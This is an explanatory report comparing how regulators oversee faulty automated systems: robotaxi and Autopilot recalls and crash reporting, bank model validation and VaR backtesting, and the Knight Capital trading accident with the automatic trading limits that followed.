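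Cruise spent three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to find out how often this could happen. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, the 100,000 test miles that California now requires before deployment would have only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. But a fleet of 950 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would encounter it between once every two years and five times a year.

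### What Cruise told regulators

The day after the crash, Cruise met with California's DMV, NHTSA and city officials. Cruise says it tried to send regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but that only part of it got through because of internet problems (Electrek, *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident*, 2024).

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found no intention to deceive, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). A bad connection can explain an incomplete video, but not why Cruise's staff failed to describe the dragging. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later report to NHTSA, 30 days after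 the crash. He adds that Quinn Emanuel's report does not cover GM's internal discussions, although GM was one of the firm's clients.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and two days later Cruise stopped all its driverless operations. The chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

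In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials or left out, not for how its car drove. They were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion GM had invested in Cruise, and losing the permit probably cost Cruise far more. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

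### How a US vehicle recall works

Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles or equipment that violate a federal safety standard or have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. There is no federal driving standard, so recalls of driving software depend on whether it has such a defect.

An investigation usually starts with crash reports, complaints or news stories. NHTSA first does a preliminary evaluation, then a more detailed engineering analysis if the problem looks serious. It can begin with only a few cases. For example, after two crash reports, it investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and it also found two public accounts of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

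Many investigations end without a recall. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers usually file one themselves. The manufacturer's report must describe the defect, the risk, the number of vehicles affected, how the company found the problem and how it will fix it. The manufacturer then notifies the owners, provides the remedy for free and tells NHTSA each quarter how many vehicles it has fixed. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy works, it can open another investigation, called a recall query.

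NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) treats automated driving systems, including their software, as "motor vehicle equipment" under the law. The duty to file a recall depends on the defect, not the type of repair, so a company that corrects a safety defect with a software update must still file one, even if every car receives the update overnight.

NHTSA made this point to Tesla in 2021, after the company had updated its Autopilot driver-assistance system without filing a recall. In a letter quoted by Teslarati, the agency asked Tesla either to file one or to explain why not. Teslarati defended Tesla, arguing that the update was an improvement rather than a response to a defect. But almost any update that makes a car safer could be described either way. If manufacturers had the final say, they could avoid recalls by calling every repair an improvement.

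Cruise and Waymo own their cars, so they have no outside owners to notify. For them, a recall mainly creates a public record of what went wrong and what the company promised to do about it. NHTSA can later check the cars' behaviour against that record.

### Did Tesla's remedy work?

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

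In 211 of them, the front of the car hit something in its path, and 14 people died, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). For 109 of these collisions, NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of those (54%), the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. Many drivers had evidently stopped paying attention, although they had met Autopilot's requirements for staying engaged.

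In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. It sent out a software update meant to keep drivers engaged and make it clearer whether Autopilot was on.

Four months later NHTSA opened a recall query. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes and several weaknesses in the remedy. Drivers had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse that choice. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall did not include other updates Tesla had released that seemed to address the same concerns. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the agency tested updated cars with the camera obscured, it could find no difference in how driver warnings began.

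Twenty crashes do not show that the remedy failed, since a fleet of two million cars would have some crashes even if the remedy worked well. The test is better evidence because it compared the warnings before and after the update, though only in one condition.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars (98.8%), according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts the cars that received the remedy and does not measure whether the remedy worked. NHTSA opened the query more than two and a half years ago and does not appear to have published a conclusion.

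One way to check an update is to ask whether it would have prevented the crashes that led to it. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes involving Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, several of them in poor visibility. Tesla's update for poor visibility might have prevented only three of the nine, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. Cruise's update did pass this check, since the company said the new software would have kept its car still on 2 October. But a developer can fix one known case without fixing similar ones. By the rule of three, confirming Cruise's fix through driving alone would have taken at least 30 million miles without a recurrence, so the company had to rely on simulation.

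### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo introduced its school bus fault in August 2025, in a routine software release that included a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on, even though the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

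Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). By then, news reports had prompted NHTSA to investigate. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

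The fix came less than two months after the first known case, which is fast compared with physical repairs. But early signs suggested it was incomplete. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that the software was fixed, according to The Robot Report. Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, saying its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

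In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of Waymo's vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

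The fix may have helped even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while NHTSA counted incidents for up to a year after the fix. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 before the fix and 60 after. The rate would have fallen from 20 a month to about five, a drop of three-quarters. Still, Waymo had said that the update addressed the cause. Either the update was incomplete or the cars sometimes pass school buses for another reason, and the query is meant to determine which.

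### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo filed at least four more recalls in 2026. In April an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo had no software fix ready, so it stopped its cars from driving when and where fast roads were likely to flood. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls this an interim remedy. The restriction took effect the same day on all 3,791 vehicles, because limiting where a car may drive is much quicker than developing software to handle a new hazard.

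Closed freeway lanes were harder for Waymo to handle. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars around San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes, so Waymo restricted freeway driving again. The company updated the software in June and began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

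In November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It said three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where someone is directing traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, but was still developing a remedy for it.

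The June update was supposed to help the cars recognise construction zones, so the ban suggests it was not enough. The ban also shows an advantage of California's permits over federal recalls. The DMV could take the cars off the freeways before anyone had found a remedy, whereas NHTSA usually investigates while the cars keep driving.

### Reporting crashes to NHTSA

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required the companies it names to report crashes involving automated vehicles or driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

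NHTSA relaxed the rules in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated vehicles, the five-day rule also covers crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information.

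Companies no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes that lead only to a tow. Consumer Reports criticises this change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program but misses*, arguing that regulators need more data on these systems. NHTSA replies that minor crashes are less likely to reveal anything it can act on.

The current Order runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to make it permanent through regulation, but had not yet published a proposal when it issued *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) in May.

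The Order covers only crashes, which is a serious gap. It did not require Waymo to report that its cars were passing school buses, because they had not hit anything. Near misses are more common than crashes and could reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, but NHTSA has declined to add them, citing the burden on companies. Yet it already requires Zoox to report lane departures and traffic citations, so it could ask the same of other robotaxi companies.

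### Why crash counts are not crash rates

The Order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so its crash counts cannot show which system is safer. If one company has 40 crashes over 10 million miles and another has 20 over 1 million, the second has half as many crashes but five times the crash rate (20 per million miles against 4). Waymo's comparison with human drivers avoids this problem because the company publishes its driverless mileage.

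Differences in how companies learn about crashes also distort the counts. Tesla's cars send it crash data automatically, while most of its competitors rely mainly on customers' claims, so Tesla may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them. But Tesla also misses many crashes, because it mostly receives data when an airbag or a similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. A damaged antenna or a poor phone signal can also stop the data from reaching Tesla.

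For this reason, NHTSA went beyond a simple comparison of crash counts in its case against Autopilot and examined individual crashes to see whether an attentive driver could have avoided them. This can reveal a defect without mileage data, but it cannot show how often the defect causes a crash. A permanent rule could require companies to report mileage for each system and type of road. That would allow rough comparisons, but companies would still differ in how they learn about crashes.

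## Bank models from validation to daily testing

NHTSA usually learns about faulty driving software from crash reports, complaints or the news. A bank can check some of its models much sooner, because each day's trading shows whether the previous day's forecast of losses was too low. Banks approve most of their models themselves and need a supervisor's permission for only a few, mainly those that determine how much capital they must hold.

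US regulators set out how banks should do this in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with a shorter version, SR 26-2.

### How a bank approves its own model

Suppose a bank has built a model to predict which credit card applicants will fail to repay. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice before and after the bank starts using it.

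The bank enters the model in an inventory of all the models it is using or developing. This helps it spot shared weaknesses. If five models rely on the same estimate of future unemployment, one bad estimate will make all five wrong.

The bank then assesses the model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business relies on it. A model that decides who gets a credit card is material, while one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch probably isn't. The bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on the list and watch whether its use grows. A material model needs thorough testing, especially if it is complex or depends on doubtful assumptions.

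The developers test the model on customers whose records they did not use to build it, and on customers from a different period. The second test is usually harder, because a model built on years of low unemployment may work well on other customers from those years but fail in a recession.

Independent validation comes next. The guidance bases it on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who have the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. If they can't assess its theory directly, they may use tools that show which inputs drive its results, or compare it with other models.

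They also compare the model's predictions with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 new cardholders will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, chance alone will rarely produce more than about 230, so 300 would suggest a fault in the model. But a recession makes many people default together, so validators have to work out whether the extra defaults reflect a faulty model or a bad economy. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can count its bad loans much more easily than its mistaken refusals.

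Banks keep monitoring a model after approving it, because customers, products and markets change. If performance moves outside the bank's limits, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Hospitals had no comparable guidance when they adopted Epic's sepsis model, and many relied on the accuracy Epic reported.

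### What the 2026 guidance leaves to the banks

SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank just for skipping a validation, but can act if the bank's lending has become unsafe as a result.

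SR 11-7 was only guidance too, but banks spent heavily on following it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that banks complained that examiners applied it more rigidly than intended. Some of the industry wanted to keep it. The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group, told the government that it was still "an effective foundation" and asked for clarification (CBA (2025)).

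The new version, SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. It also puts less weight on independence than SR 11-7, which discussed separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their authority to challenge developers. SR 26-2 says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank is organised. That is true, but an examiner can check a reporting line in minutes and needs much longer to judge whether a review was rigorous. In Britain, independent validation is still one of the Prudential Regulation Authority's five principles for managing models, published in 2023.

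The guidance also accepts that a bank may use a model before validating it, for example if there is an urgent business need. A model built before a sudden recession may be worse than an unvalidated replacement. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the new model's limitations and consider controls, such as closer monitoring or a cap on its use. This resembles a staged rollout. If the bank let an unvalidated credit card model approve only $5 million of lending, it could lose no more than that from a serious fault. However, the guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation, and urgency tends to put more pressure on validators to approve the model.

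The biggest gap is that SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or act on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that interviews the applicants. Banks are supposed to rely on their general risk management for the excluded systems.

### The missing request for information

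The agencies promised to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since. They had made an earlier request in March 2021, when five federal agencies asked how financial institutions use and control AI, according to regreport.info's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021).

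By June 2026, examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October, three US regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a new set of questions and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

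On 4 November the OCC issued its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, following a recent executive order. The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It suggests classifying a system by the harm it could do and how much it can do without a human, rather than by how advanced it is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

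The framework distinguishes between a human who approves each action beforehand and one who watches and can step in. It also suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. But it sets no enforceable standards either, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. Most of its suggestions describe what a bank "may" do.

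### The model that a supervisor does approve

Market risk is the risk of losing money when the prices of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets move. To guard against it, banks must hold capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. A large US trading bank needs its regulator's written approval before it can use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold for market risk. The regulation also requires independent validation of the model, and the regulator can withdraw its approval.

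The traditional measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is $20 million, the bank expects to lose more than $20 million on one trading day in 100. Formally, this VaR is the smallest amount that the next day's loss has no more than a 1% probability of exceeding. A bank can estimate VaR by applying each of the past 500 days' price movements to today's portfolio and ranking the resulting losses. About five of the 500 should be worse than the VaR.

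Capital has to cover a longer period because a bank may be unable to sell everything in a day. Banks often estimate ten-day VaR by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, which here gives about $63 million. The US rule then requires capital of at least three times the 60-day average of ten-day VaR, or about $190 million here. It also requires, among other things, a similar charge based on a past period of market stress.

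A bank can therefore reduce its capital by underestimating its VaR. To discourage this, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published a test in 1996. The bank compares its one-day VaR with its trading result on each of the last 250 trading days, about a year. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR counts as an exception. An accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average (1% of 250). The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone and sets the multiplier.

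If exceptions are independent, the chance that an accurate model has exactly *k* of them is:

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Increase in capital | Chance with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | None | 89.2% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 13% | 6.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 17% | 2.7% |
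| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 22% | 1.0% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 33% | 0.03% |

The increases are meant to correct for the error that the exceptions imply. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 13% larger than the loss exceeded on 2%, so the rule raises the bank's capital by 13%.

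### What 250 days can and cannot show

An accurate model has about an 11% chance of falling outside the green zone, so the Basel Committee treats yellow as a warning. The bank can then try to persuade its supervisor that the model is sound. Red is much stronger evidence that the model is flawed, since an accurate one would land there only about once in 4,000 tests.

But many poor models pass. The next table shows a model's likely test results if losses really exceed its VaR on 1%, 2% or 3% of days.

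| True rate of exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model that produces exceptions on 2% of days, twice the intended 1%, still has a 44% chance of a green result. More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a test that flags models with 15 or more exceptions would wrongly flag an accurate model about 8% of the time and miss the 2% model about 10% of the time. But 1,000 days is about four years, during which the bank's portfolio, the markets and probably the model itself would change. Waymo has the same difficulty when it pools miles driven by different versions of its software.

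The test also ignores the size of each loss. A bank that exceeds a $20 million VaR four times is in the green zone whether it loses $21 million or $500 million each time. Exceptions also tend to cluster, because turbulent days follow one another. Berkowitz and O'Brien found this in a 2002 study of six large US banks, whose models were mostly too cautious but sometimes badly underestimated losses for several days. Clustering makes the probabilities in the tables less reliable, and it can raise many banks' capital requirements in the middle of a crisis. After markets fell in March 2020, the EU let supervisors disregard exceptions that did not come from faults in the model.

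Newer international standards address some of these weaknesses. They base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, which reflects the size of large losses. They keep the 250-day VaR test and its zones, but the multiplier runs from 1.5 to 2 instead of from 3 to 4. They also test each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level has to calculate its capital with a standard formula instead of the bank's model.

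The US has been slow to adopt these standards, and its market risk rule uses the multipliers from 3 to 4. Those multipliers may change, since on 19 March 2026 the agencies asked for comments on proposals to modernise their capital rules, according to the OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026).

### Giving reasons for refusing credit

A credit scoring model doesn't need a regulator's approval, but the law restricts which models a lender can use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, a US lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The law makes no exception for complicated models, so a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't explain the refusals, however accurate the model is. By contrast, the FDA did not require IDx-DR to give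 patients reasons for its results.

In a traditional scorecard, each fact about the applicant adds or removes points, so the lender can easily find the reasons for a rejection. Suppose the pass mark is 640 and an applicant scores 600. Compared with a typical applicant who just passed, the applicant lost 35 points for high card balances, 20 for a short credit history and 5 for a late payment, but gained 20 for income. The lender would give the high balances and short history as the main reasons.

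In a more complex model, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. Lenders then need a method for dividing the score among the facts, such as Shapley values, which average each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added. Different methods can rank the reasons differently, so a lender may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the refusal. Validators therefore need to test the explanations as well as the scores, for example by changing the fact named in the explanation and checking whether the score improves.

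Fair lending law also bars lenders from treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. Many lenders also test for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking model disadvantages one group without good enough justification. If a model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7, below the 0.8 that testers often use as a warning level. The lender can then look for a model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask about race, so testers have to estimate it from names and addresses.

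Federal regulators have been retreating from this second kind of test. The OCC told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove it from the lending regulation. In April 2026 the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The withdrawal did not change the legal duty to give reasons, and some state laws still cover disparate impact. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state alleged, among other things, that it had failed to test its AI models for unfair effects.

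Federal Reserve vice chair Michelle Bowman has said that using AI directly in individual customers' credit decisions raises more substantial legal problems than other uses (Orrick (2026)). A lender might reasonably start with uses such as fraud detection, where a person can often check the result before a customer loses anything.

### Are banks too lenient with their own models?

Validators are open to an obvious criticism because they work for the bank whose models they judge. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, a few months after a new VaR model had roughly halved the reported risk of the unit responsible. The bank's own validators had approved the model when SR 11-7 was already in force. According to the bank's later report, the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average,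 which made the market look much less volatile than it was.

Defenders of the system reply that banks have good reasons to be strict, because they lose their own money when a model is wrong and supervisors can raise their capital requirements and examine their work. This argument is persuasive for models that predict the bank's own losses, but weaker when the harm falls on someone else. A bank that sells its bad mortgages to investors may lose little. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses some profit, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home.

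Even for market risk, a bank can lower its capital requirement by understating its VaR, despite the penalty for exceptions. A bank that reported half its true VaR would have about 30 exceptions a year if its results were normally distributed. Its multiplier would rise from 3 to 4, but its capital requirement would still be a third lower than if it had reported the full VaR. If a bank reported a VaR 12% too low, its true exception rate would be about 2%, and after the likely penalties it would hold about 4% less capital on average than with an accurate model. The supervisor's power to withdraw approval is a stronger deterrent, but it works only if examiners investigate and are willing to act.

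Examiners' power to criticise banks is in dispute. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that restrict it, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The OCC argues that its revised policies focus on problems that materially affect safety and legal compliance. They also allow it to act against a large bank for practices it would tolerate in a small one (Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*). Focusing on serious problems makes sense when examiners have limited time, but a weak validation may look minor until the model has failed and lost the bank money.

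## Knight Capital and automatic limits on trading algorithms

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Trading software can do this much damage before anyone works out what is wrong with it, so US and European regulators require firms to put automatic limits on it.

Knight's software was an ordinary program with fixed rules, not AI. The case still matters for AI because the new code worked, and the failure came from the way Knight installed it. Even thorough testing of an AI model doesn't protect against that kind of mistake.

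### What happened on 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The fullest account of what followed is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

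The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting on each order, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

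From 27 July Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one of them, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. Knight probably learned little from installing the code in stages, because the exchange's programme had not started and the new code had no real orders to handle.

On 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling 397 million shares, or nearly 1.9 million per customer order.

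Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

### Why Knight's staff could not stop it in time

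Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

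Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they returned the seven servers where the new code was working to the previous version. This is a standard response to a bad update, but it spread the fault, because Power Peg began handling new orders on those servers too.

### The US market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it took effect in July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges and covers their own trading and their customers'.

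The broker must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is clearly wrong, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The broker must control these checks, so that a customer trading through the broker's connection cannot switch them off. Under the rule, the broker chooses the limits, but the controls must be "reasonably designed".

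The broker must review its own controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must sign a certificate that they comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, but the reviews behind the certificate were weak. Knight's first assessment mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

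Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend exercise to quote prices on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Tesla and Waymo faced similar doubts about whether their recalls fixed more than the known cases. A limit on the whole firm's position would have covered both of Knight's accidents, although they had different causes.

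The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm. One lesson for other brokers in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that they should have controls that halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal.

### Europe's rules for trading algorithms

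The EU's equivalent is much more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, covers an algorithm from its first test to its shutdown. Britain kept the rules after leaving the EU.

A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems and check that the algorithm communicates properly with each exchange. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise its release and every substantial update. Before release, the firm must cap the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of exchanges it uses. The firm is supposed to set these caps cautiously and watch a new algorithm more closely, even if the algorithm has worked well on another exchange. This amounts to a staged rollout, but the firm decides when to raise the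 caps.

The table compares some of the other requirements with what Knight had.

| Stage | RTS 6 | Knight in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing live software | A designated person reviews each material change | No second check |
| Before each order | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | A price limit that did not cover the 212 orders |
| Repeated trades | A throttle disables the system after a set number of repeats, until a designated person re-enables it | No comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |
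| During trading | Automatic alerts within five seconds | A screen that staff had to watch |
| Emergency | A kill function that immediately cancels any or all unexecuted orders | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

Alerts alone would not have been enough. Knight averaged almost 1,500 trades a second, so it would have made about 7,400 in the five seconds RTS 6 allows for an alert, before anyone had begun to react. The throttle and the order limits work without staff having to react.

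Each year the firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months, and validate its algorithms and controls. As in banks, the firm's own staff do the validation. The risk department writes the report, internal auditors check it and senior management approves it.

A firm could follow these rules and still miss a fault like Knight's if it checked each child order separately, because each might be small. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, therefore expects firms to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order. At Knight, that check would have blocked the first child order that took the total above what the customer had asked for.

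ESMA wrote the briefing after a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022 and a review of firms' controls in 2024. The review found that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was more positive after checking ten trading firms against RTS 6. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that all ten had adequate controls on orders. Firms released algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that they examined closely. The weaknesses were mostly in testing and paperwork. Some firms simulated too few kinds of market stress, and some had not recorded who was responsible for which control. Two of the ten gave the FCA formal assurances, called attestations, that they would put things right, according to its *Information on algorithmic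 trading controls* (2025).

### Stopping a system before anyone knows what is wrong

Suppose SMARS had been set to stop automatically when its unwanted position reached $200 million, a hundred times the limit on the account where the trades were accumulating. Knight built up its $6.65 billion position at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so it would have reached $200 million in under a minute and a half. If it had then lost about 7% of that position, as it did of the real one, the accident would have cost about $14 million instead of $460 million.

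Nobody would have needed to know about Power Peg or the eighth server. Staff could have looked for the fault while the system was off, so removing the wrong code would have done no further harm.

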